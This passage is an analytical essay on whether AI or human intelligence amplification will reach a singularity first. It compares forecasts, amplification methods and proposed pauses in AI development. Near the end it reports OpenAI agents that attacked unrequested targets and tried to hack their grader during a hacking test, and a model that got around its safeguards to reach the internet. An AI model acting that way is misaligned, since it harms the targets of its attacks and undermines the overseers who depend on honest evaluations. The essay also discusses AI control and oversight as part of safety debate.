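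Vinge thought that advances in AI would often be useful for intelligence amplification, and vice versa. Neural networks already turn the brain signals of paralysed patients into words, and an AI that was good at biology could shorten the search for the next treatment. But children would still take years to grow up. An AI able to speed up such research enormously would probably speed up AI research even more, because AI research doesn't involve that wait.

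If enhanced people decided not to build such an AI, or found it too difficult, the loop would have to run through human brains at the speed of biology. Yudkowsky thought that enhanced people might succeed at AI where ordinary programmers had failed, so amplification might matter most if AI is slightly too hard for unenhanced people to build. If enhanced people couldn't build it either, they could still produce successive generations of smarter children, which might double the pace of research about every twenty-five years.

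## When could each route arrive?

A genetically enhanced child would need about twenty-five years to become a researcher, so any estimate for the genetic version of the amplification route must add that time to the child's date of birth. AI development has no similar fixed delay, and people have been guessing when it will succeed since 1965.

### How the old forecasts fared

Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he expected that machine to lead to an intelligence explosion. Neither had happened by the end of the century.

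In 1993, Vinge expected people to have the means of creating superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now about four years away. By "the event" he meant the creation of a greater-than-human mind by any of his four routes, including biology.

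Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and that part of his forecast has held up. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of a human brain between 2002 and 2032. The largest supercomputers now do more than a billion billion operations a second, more than most estimates for a brain. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, so he thought machines would think only after their hardware had substantially surpassed the brain's raw power. AI has since advanced much further than amplification, though Vinge thought amplification was very likely a much easier route than pure AI.

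Kurzweil has long expected AI to reach human level by 2029 and humans to merge with machines in 2045. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a character, people took it for the human 73% of the time in five-minute conversations. The bet requires much longer interviews, but Kurzweil may well win it. But passing for a person is easier than doing a scientist's job, so he could win without any smarter-than-human mind driving progress.

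### What forecasters expect from AI

Many of the most widely discussed short-timeline forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. By early 2026 the group had pushed its forecasts back, expecting fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian.

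After that, its dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. His median is the date by which he thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

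The largest change came in November, five days after METR published its study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when two kinds of AI will arrive. A company has a "superhuman AI researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All of the forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. The forecasters put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

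They reached these dates by extending several trends. The recent trend in "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing, gives July or September 2027. The trend in how productive people feel AI makes them gives mid-2028, and the rising share of Anthropic's work that AI does gives late 2027. The rough agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods depend heavily on information from one company.

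Their most detailed method gives February 2027. The forecasters used their model to generate thousands of possible futures, then kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress at least about 1.7 times by November 2026, as they think METR's findings imply. But in August, the chance of that was less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model. If what happened was nearly impossible under the model, there is little reason to trust the few futures that match it. The forecasters concede that they published quickly and may have made mistakes.

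Others who took METR's study seriously expect slightly later dates. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat less than a 50% chance, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the people who hold such views are still a small group and that many of their premises remain hotly contested. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's board, thinks there is a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, but the magazine treats his date as an outlier even among those who fear AI most.

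OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Altman said when he announced the goal that the company might fail completely. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI can do research projects that take people months.

Larger groups of forecasters expect a longer wait. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the resulting report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave 2047. Because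 the experts' dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, their figures imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and the chance doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s.

In late July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus listed forecasts of October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a weaker version. The stronger system must be able to assemble a complicated model car, among other things. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this definition is too strict because robotics lags behind, so an AI could do most remote office work and still fail. It also argues that the definition is too loose, because a system might pass without being able to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

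| Event | Who gives the date | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace all human AI researchers | AI Futures forecasters, November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI's target | March 2028 |
| "Weakly general" AI | Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| General AI, including robotics | Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2042 |
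| AI beats a 90th-percentile professional at all mainly non-physical jobs | Expert panel, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines can do every occupation | AI researchers, December 2024 | 2098 |

### Why the dates are decades apart

The 2042 and 2098 in the table come from the same survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes its latest round, in which AI Impacts questioned 1,580 researchers at the end of 2024. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation at about the same time as they can do every task, yet the researchers' answers for the two were 56 years apart. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but people apparently picture different things when they hear "truck driver" and "task". Small differences in wording can therefore account for a lot of the disagreement between forecasts.

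The forecast year for a 50% chance that AI could do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Anyone who answered today would also have seen almost two more years of progress. The researchers who know most about that progress are probably underrepresented, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its names from.

Even forecasters who agree on the event and the method can be years apart. In August the AI Futures Project used a simple calculation. Let u be how many times faster software engineers work thanks to AI. The group assumed that u − 1, the extra speed, doubles at a constant rate, and Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would exist once u reached 20. His best guesses were that u was 2 and that u − 1 doubled every five months. The extra speed then has to rise from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings,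 or 21 months. The result is sensitive to what u is now:

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (what Anthropic's staff said in April) | 3.6 months | June 2027 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's guess) | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 times (roughly his lower bound) | 5 months | May 2030 |

Nobody can measure u very well, so three years of disagreement is quite reasonable.

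A deeper disagreement is about whether benchmark scores predict how well AI does real work, which is messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI, and finds that AI can handle much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart would predict. These data are better evidence about ordinary work than benchmark scores are. But Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less and is where METR found its speed-up.

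Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow, which favours the shorter dates. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with eighteen months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat. Company leaders were mostly slightly too fast, and what they expected within six months took between six and eighteen. Todd had forecast rapid progress himself and was also too slow. Eighteen months is a short period, though, and it would be risky to assume that the same people will be wrong in the same direction about 2040.

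Forecasters also tend to revise their dates in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks the published dates of individual forecasters. Almost all of those who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, and all of those who changed them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. It notes that rational forecasters should not be able to predict which way they will change their minds next. A run of changes in the same direction suggests that people are reacting gradually to the news, or to one another.

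### Dating the smarter children

Forecasters have paid far less attention to intelligence amplification than to AI. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, the fullest comparison of the techniques, gives no arrival dates. We can still estimate some by adding up the time each step would take.

Parents can already choose among embryos by predicted IQ. A couple who started treatment now might have a child in 2028, who could be working as a researcher from about 2053, or from 2046 if she were a prodigy who started at eighteen. Embryo selection would raise her expected IQ by only about five to seven points. That would make her a slightly better researcher but not a superhuman one, and many people without any enhancement would still be cleverer.

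Repeated selection in the laboratory might do much more, but it has more steps:

1. **Eggs and sperm.** Katsuhiko Hayashi, whose laboratory in Osaka is among the leaders in this field, told The Guardian in 2025 that he was about seven years from making human eggs and sperm. That would be 2032.
2. **Safety.** Researchers would have to repeat the selection many times and show, first in animals, that the offspring were healthy. Five years would be quick, so say 2037.
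3. **Birth.** The first children would arrive in about 2038, if some country allowed it.
4. **Growing up.** They would begin research in about 2063.

Hayashi's seven years is one scientist's guess about his own work, and the five years for safety is my own assumption, so the total could easily be wrong by a decade or two.

An intelligence explosion by this method would take longer still. Even if the first enhanced researchers found the next improvement immediately, the children who carried it would not start work until about 2089.

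### Dating the methods for adults

For gene editing in adults, only the research and the trials take time. If researchers needed ten years to get it working in the brain, and the usual trials and approval took another ten, treatment would start in about 2046. Scientists willing to try it on themselves might start in 2036. No published estimate supports the ten years for research, and working out how to reach the neurons might take far longer.

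The size of the gain is just as uncertain. The *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* gives an optimistic limit of 30 to 45 points, which would raise a scientist with an IQ of 145 to at least 175, a score that about one person in 3.5 million reaches. The five points that seemed more realistic would raise her to 150, and she might not notice the difference.

By the same overview's rough estimate, an implant would probably need more than a million connections with the brain to have a major effect on problem-solving. Present devices make fewer than 10,000, so the number would have to grow at least a hundredfold. In 2011 Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would take until about 2073. Neuralink hopes to go much faster. Its first patient's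 implant had 1,024 electrodes, and in 2025 the company aimed for 25,000 by 2028. If it met that target and kept up the pace, it would pass a million in about 2033.

The two ways of counting give estimates forty years apart, and reaching a million would not be enough. Current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, and nobody knows how to write software that would help a brain reason. The overview therefore favors connecting brain tissue to brain tissue, because neurons can already work with one another. Joining two people's brains might need only about a hundredth as many connections and could be feasible soon. But the two would remain separate people, and it's unclear whether the connection would let them solve problems they couldn't solve by talking.

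Whole brain emulation is the hardest route to predict. Biologists had a map of 302 neurons in 1986 and one of about 140,000 in 2024, so the number doubled about every 4.3 years. A human brain is another nineteen doublings away, so at the same pace they would finish mapping one in about 2106. This estimate uses only two data points and covers only the map. According to the overview, scientists know little about the processes in a neuron that take longer than about five seconds, which thinking depends on. There is no trend from which to predict when they will understand those processes.

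| Method | Smarter researchers from about | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among embryos | 2053 | 5 to 7 IQ points |
| Repeated selection | 2063 | Perhaps 50 points |
| Editing adults' brains | 2036 to 2046 | About 5 points, or 45 at best |
| Implants | 2033 to 2073, before any trials | Unknown |
| Whole brain emulation | 2106 for the map alone | None at first, but easy to copy and speed up |

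### What would have to be true for humans to come first?

Repeated selection would arrive first only if AI able to drive research were not built until about 2063, more than thirty-five years later than the AI Futures forecasters expect. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of those forecasters, gave a 20% chance that even an automated coder would not exist by January 2035. He made that estimate before METR's study led forecasters to move their dates earlier.

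The expert panel's forecast gives amplified humans a better chance of coming first. It implies about a 40% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2065. If we guess, perhaps generously, that repeated selection has a one in four chance of working on schedule, amplified humans would come first about 10% of the time. That is probably too high, because the panel was forecasting when AI would beat skilled professionals at everything from law to accounting. An AI that only had to take over AI research could arrive years earlier and start an explosion.

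The other possibility is a treatment for adults. It would have to arrive in the 2030s, work near the top of the estimated range and go to people who were already excellent researchers, and AI would still have to arrive about ten years later than the shortest forecasts. This is all possible, but on present evidence the AI route looks likely to come first, mainly because it only needs current progress to continue, while every strong form of amplification needs a breakthrough.

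The 2024 *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* concedes that the baby has to grow up, but adds that "we probably have time". This assumes that some decades remain, which a reader could dispute while accepting the paper's biology.

### How much can AI speed up the other route?

AI could shorten some of the steps. If it made the laboratory work for repeated selection ten times as fast, the eleven years before the first pregnancy would become about one, the child would be born in 2028, and she would start research in 2053 instead of 2063. That saves only ten of the thirty-seven years, because childhood takes up most of the rest. If AI only doubled the speed of the laboratory work, she would start in about 2057.

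Laboratory work might not speed up that much anyway, because experiments on living things take time. Chan and colleagues add that specialised materials need supply chains and regulators have to give permission, and they think even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much for these reasons. With gene editing in adults, a tenfold speed-up in the laboratory would bring the date forward from 2046 to about 2037, but the ten years of trials would remain, because doctors have to wait five years to learn whether a change to the brain is safe for that long.

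Emulation would gain more from AI than the other methods would, because tracing neurons through millions of images is work a computer can do. If AI halved the doubling time, the map of a human brain would be ready in about 2065. A partly successful emulation could in turn be a major advance in AI, and the AI route might then arrive before anyone had finished emulating a person.

If an AI could do the biologists' research for them, the AI route would already have arrived. Only the weaker help that AI can give before then affects which route arrives first, and that help saves years, not decades.

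A stall in AI, whether from a chip shortage, low returns to research, or a deliberate pause, would give amplification more time. But a stall that began in 2028 would have to last at least until the 2050s for a generation of enhanced children to grow up. Funding for AI research became scarce in the 1970s and again from the late 1980s, and each of those periods ended within about a decade.

The effect on intelligence amplification would also depend on why AI stalled. If computing power stopped improving, brain emulation would stall too, as would the more ambitious implants. Embryo selection would hardly suffer, because geneticists could still collect data and work with cells. If AI fell short of expectations, amplification would therefore probably be biological, and its timing would still depend on how long pregnancy and schooling take.

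### How the definition moves the date

The date also depends on whether the singularity means the moment when smarter minds begin to drive progress or a merger of people with machines. If AI took over AI research in 2028 and most of science by 2030, the singularity would arrive by 2030 under the first definition. If these systems then needed five years to design a safe brain-computer interface for healthy people, and trials took another ten, it would arrive in 2045 under the second. Kurzweil also predicts 2045, although he assumes much slower progress in AI.

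The choice of definition matters just as much on the amplification route. If, in 2063, repeated selection produced researchers smarter than anyone before them while AI was still only an assistant, smarter minds would be driving progress from that year. But no one would have merged with a machine, so by Kurzweil's definition the singularity would not yet have happened.

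## Could the amplification route come first, and would it be safer?

If AI development continues at anything like its present pace, the amplification route will probably not come first. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligent AI made with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They propose an international ban on developing one, and they want people to use the time gained to make humans smarter.

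### Halting AI to make humans smarter

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* They support research on amplification but think it is still in its infancy and offers far less room for ever-greater intelligence than AI does. They compare the problem to building a cyborg horse, part animal and part machine, that could keep up with the fastest racing car. Engineers might in principle build one, but nobody could have done it with the technology of 1908, when Ford introduced the mass-market Model T, even by starting twenty years before the first mass-market car left the assembly line.

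They still favour amplification because smarter people might find a way out of the danger from AI. The comparison with horses and cars leaves this out, since a faster horse could not have changed anyone's mind about cars.

They have similar doubts about brain–computer interfaces, because a fast connection would not be enough. To teach someone a skill faster than she could learn it by reading, an implant would have to fit the new knowledge into her existing beliefs and abilities, and scientists are far from knowing how the brain stores those. Even if scientists found out, she might control ten computers by thought, while an AI could control a million and work ten thousand times faster. Work on amplification might also speed up AI, because AI researchers could learn enough from the half-finished brain research to improve their own systems first.

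In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen describes Yudkowsky's hope as he understands it. Governments would delay superhuman AI for a while, though the delay would be unstable. In the meantime, amplification would produce some very intelligent people, who would solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals that people intend. On this plan, amplification comes first only so that smarter people can make the AI route safe.

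Vinge did not believe such a delay was possible. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he wrote, progress would continue, because a country that banned such a powerful technology would only ensure that somebody else got it first. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that this seems to be an objection to a pause that China does not join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone who matters. Mowshowitz presumes he would not, since Amodei also cites AI's benefits and believes people can build it safely.

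Vinge's claim seems too strong. Dozens of countries prohibit the birth of gene-edited children, and He Jiankui's experiment in 2018 did not start a race. But no industry was earning billions from this use of gene editing, and a ban on AI would face far more commercial and military pressure. If supporters of an AI ban wanted to use the extra time to amplify intelligence through gene editing, they might also have to get the bans on gene-edited children relaxed.

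### Would smarter people make AI less dangerous?

Even if governments could delay AI, smarter people might make it more dangerous, because many of them would work on building it. Benson-Tilsen takes this objection seriously but thinks amplification would on balance lower existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future.

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument uses a test that Nick Bostrom helped to devise for proposals to enhance people. He asks whether AI would become less dangerous if people became less intelligent, and thinks it would not. It would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the safest one, so a higher level would probably be safer. He admits that this is not really a proof. The answer to his question is also less obvious than he suggests, because there would be no danger from AI if nobody had ever been clever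 enough to build a computer. The test works better for a change that happens now, when companies already know how to train powerful models and a less intelligent population would mostly be worse at controlling them.

His stronger argument is that doing good takes more understanding than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. People who want a powerful AI can also learn from each failure and try again, but if a failure would kill everyone, the first superhuman AI has to be safe at the first attempt. Safety researchers therefore couldn't rely on trial and error, so extra intelligence should help them more than it helps people who only want a powerful AI.

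Whether amplification helps enough depends on how much it speeds up AI development and safety research. Suppose that, when the first enhanced researchers start their careers, ordinary researchers would need another twenty years to build a superhuman AI and another thirty to learn how to make one safe. If the enhanced researchers double the pace of both, the AI arrives after ten years and the safety methods after fifteen. The gap is shorter, but the AI still arrives before anyone knows how to control it. If they instead triple the pace of safety research but speed up AI development by only a quarter, because chip supply limits it, the safety methods arrive after ten years and the AI after sixteen.

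I made up these numbers, but any equal speed-up leaves the order unchanged. Amplification therefore makes AI safer only if it favours safety research by a wide enough margin. It might not, because safety researchers also need to run experiments on powerful models. Enhanced people would also choose what to work on, and AI companies would try hard to hire them. Yudkowsky expected in 1998 that the first enhanced people would soon write a self-improving AI, but he now hopes they would solve alignment instead.

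Benson-Tilsen offers several reasons why they might choose well:

- **Smarter researchers would see the danger sooner.** Someone who understands exponential growth is afraid of a pandemic after the first thousand cases. In the same way, he thinks, a sufficiently clever AI researcher would realize that nobody could control what she was building. He concedes that even very clever people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this gets harder as the danger becomes more concrete.
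- **Their opinion would carry weight.** AI researchers can now dismiss warnings from outsiders who know less about AI. They would find that harder if a large number of people who were plainly cleverer and better informed nearly all told them to stop.
- **There would be less reason to build AI.** If millions of human geniuses were already curing diseases, people would not need to gamble on a machine to do it.

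Today's leaders of AI companies are a problem for the first of these. Amodei has worked on the risks of AI since at least 2016 and writes about losing control of it, yet he continues to build more capable models because he thinks that careful companies make the outcome better. He and Yudkowsky disagree about strategy, and a higher IQ would not necessarily resolve that disagreement. The point about opinion assumes that the more intelligent people would agree with Benson-Tilsen. If they split evenly, both sides could cite them, and opinion might not shift.

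The argument about abundance depends on timing. Amodei went into AI because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Enhanced children born today would still be in primary school by then. So human geniuses could remove the motive for building AI only if something else had already held AI back for decades.

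Benson-Tilsen responds to the complaint that society sends too many clever people into AI development by arguing that changing society is itself a hard problem that needs more brainpower. That may be true, but the first enhanced people would look for jobs in the society we have now, so they might go into AI development too.

### A sinister elite

Vinge had hoped that his list of possible amplification projects would include some clearly safer approaches to the singularity, since people would at least take part in it. When he looked back over the list, he was sure only that the projects were worth considering and might give us more options.

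Vinge was particularly worried about amplifying individuals, which he thought would create a "rather sinister elite". In the conference version of the essay he credited this point to an informal reviewer, but in the magazine version he made it himself. He argued that millions of years of evolution have taught humans to treat competition as deadly, and that an amplified human would keep that instinct. Vinge thought much of this instinct was unnecessary today, when losers can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. He wrote that a mind built from scratch "might possibly be a much more benign entity".

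The AI systems of 2026 are not good examples of such a mind, because their developers train them on huge amounts of human writing. They have not always been benign either, even though they have no evolutionary past. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Vinge's hope for machines therefore looks weaker than it did in 1993, but the human elite is no less sinister.

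How dangerous amplification would be depends on who gets the technology. Benson-Tilsen accepts that if only a few people had it, they might evade society's rules or drift away from its morals. He thinks amplification would strengthen the majority's control if it were widely available. Few parents can now afford embryo screening. Prices may fall, as the price of reading a genome has, but the first generation of amplified children would probably come mostly from rich families.

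Amplification could also change what people care about, which researchers call value drift. Vinge raised this danger when discussing immortality. A mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, and he wondered what "fellow-feeling" it could have with the person it once was.

The speed of the method affects both dangers. A child from a selected embryo acquires her values as other children do, by growing up among people, and society has decades to notice how her generation is turning out. An adult with an implant that improved every few months might surpass her colleagues and leave her former values behind before anybody could respond. An emulated brain could change faster still. The fastest methods of amplification therefore lose most of its safety advantage.

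### Using AI to solve the problem

The main alternative to waiting for smarter humans is to use AI to make AI safe. Amodei expects well-made AI systems to be among the best tools for defending people against careless or malicious ones. In 2023, when people first called for a pause, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. In his view, studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers could now make good use of the extra time from a pause because they can learn a lot from current models.

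This approach has the great advantage that the tools already exist, though people still have to judge the results. A safety researcher can check a short proof from an AI, but she may not be able to check ten thousand pages of research by a system that is cleverer than she is. If the system has the wrong goals, she has particular reason to distrust its advice on alignment. Software companies already accept many AI-written changes without human review, in a field where a mistake usually does much less harm than one in alignment would.

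In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to keep the gap manageable. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman thinks these limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases "and as human capabilities grow". He added that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is willing to let AI become.

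Amplification could matter a great deal under such a rule, because smarter people would be able to manage smarter AI. But the rule needs a definition of human capability. If it includes what people can do with AI assistants, every better assistant raises the limit for the next, and the limit may never constrain AI. If it counts only what people can do unaided, the limit would rise only as fast as amplification improved human brains.

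### How long would the delay have to be?

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours on 12 September 2026. None of the delays since then has been nearly as long as amplification needs. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels, and he stresses that pacing AI does not mean halting it.

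OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and gained access to the internet. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next model until at least January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that this delay is at least six weeks and that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from capabilities to alignment and security. Waiting for a child born today to become a researcher at twenty-five would require a delay more than 200 times as long.

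Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei would like a law that requires such a wait, which La Nación says would last 60 to 90 days. If each generation of AI takes three months to train, eight generations take two years. A 14-day wait after each one would add less than four months in total, a 60-day wait about sixteen months, and a 90-day wait about two years. By this rough estimate, the legal wait might gain the year or two that Amodei wants, though companies could recover some of that time by using their older models during the waits.

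Governments have agreed to much less. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence encourages companies to admit outside evaluators, and the United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither measure stops anyone from training a model.

The delay that amplification needs depends on when AI would otherwise take over AI research. This table uses the rough arrival dates from the previous section:

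| Method | If AI would take over in 2028 | In 2035 | In 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing adults' brains | 8 to 18 years | 1 to 11 | None |
| Implants, before any trials | 5 to 45 | 0 to 38 | 0 to 23 |
| Choosing among embryos | 25 | 18 | 3 |
| Repeated selection | 35 | 28 | 13 |
| Whole brain emulation, map only | 78 | 71 | 56 |

The enhanced researchers would then need more time to solve alignment, perhaps another ten years or more.

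With AI due in 2028, none of these methods fits into a two-year delay. People could improve their software and working methods or take the existing drugs, but they would not become smarter than today's best researchers. A delay of about ten years might be enough for scientists willing to edit their own brains, though the likely gain is small. An implant that improved reasoning might also fit, if somebody invented one, but it would bring the dangers of rapid change. Repeated selection, which has the best prospect of a large gain, needs a ban lasting more than a generation.

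A delay could last that long without anyone planning it. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block the training of models above certain capability levels unless their safeguards are good enough. OpenAI likewise wants companies to show sufficient safeguards before going past each threshold. If alignment is fairly easy, companies will meet these conditions within a few years, and nobody will need enhanced researchers to solve it. If it is extremely hard, a government that enforced the conditions might hold AI back for decades, which would give enhanced children time to grow up and work on the problem.

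The conditions would have to be strict, and regulators would have to recognize that the safeguards were not good enough. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks the company would find out in time.
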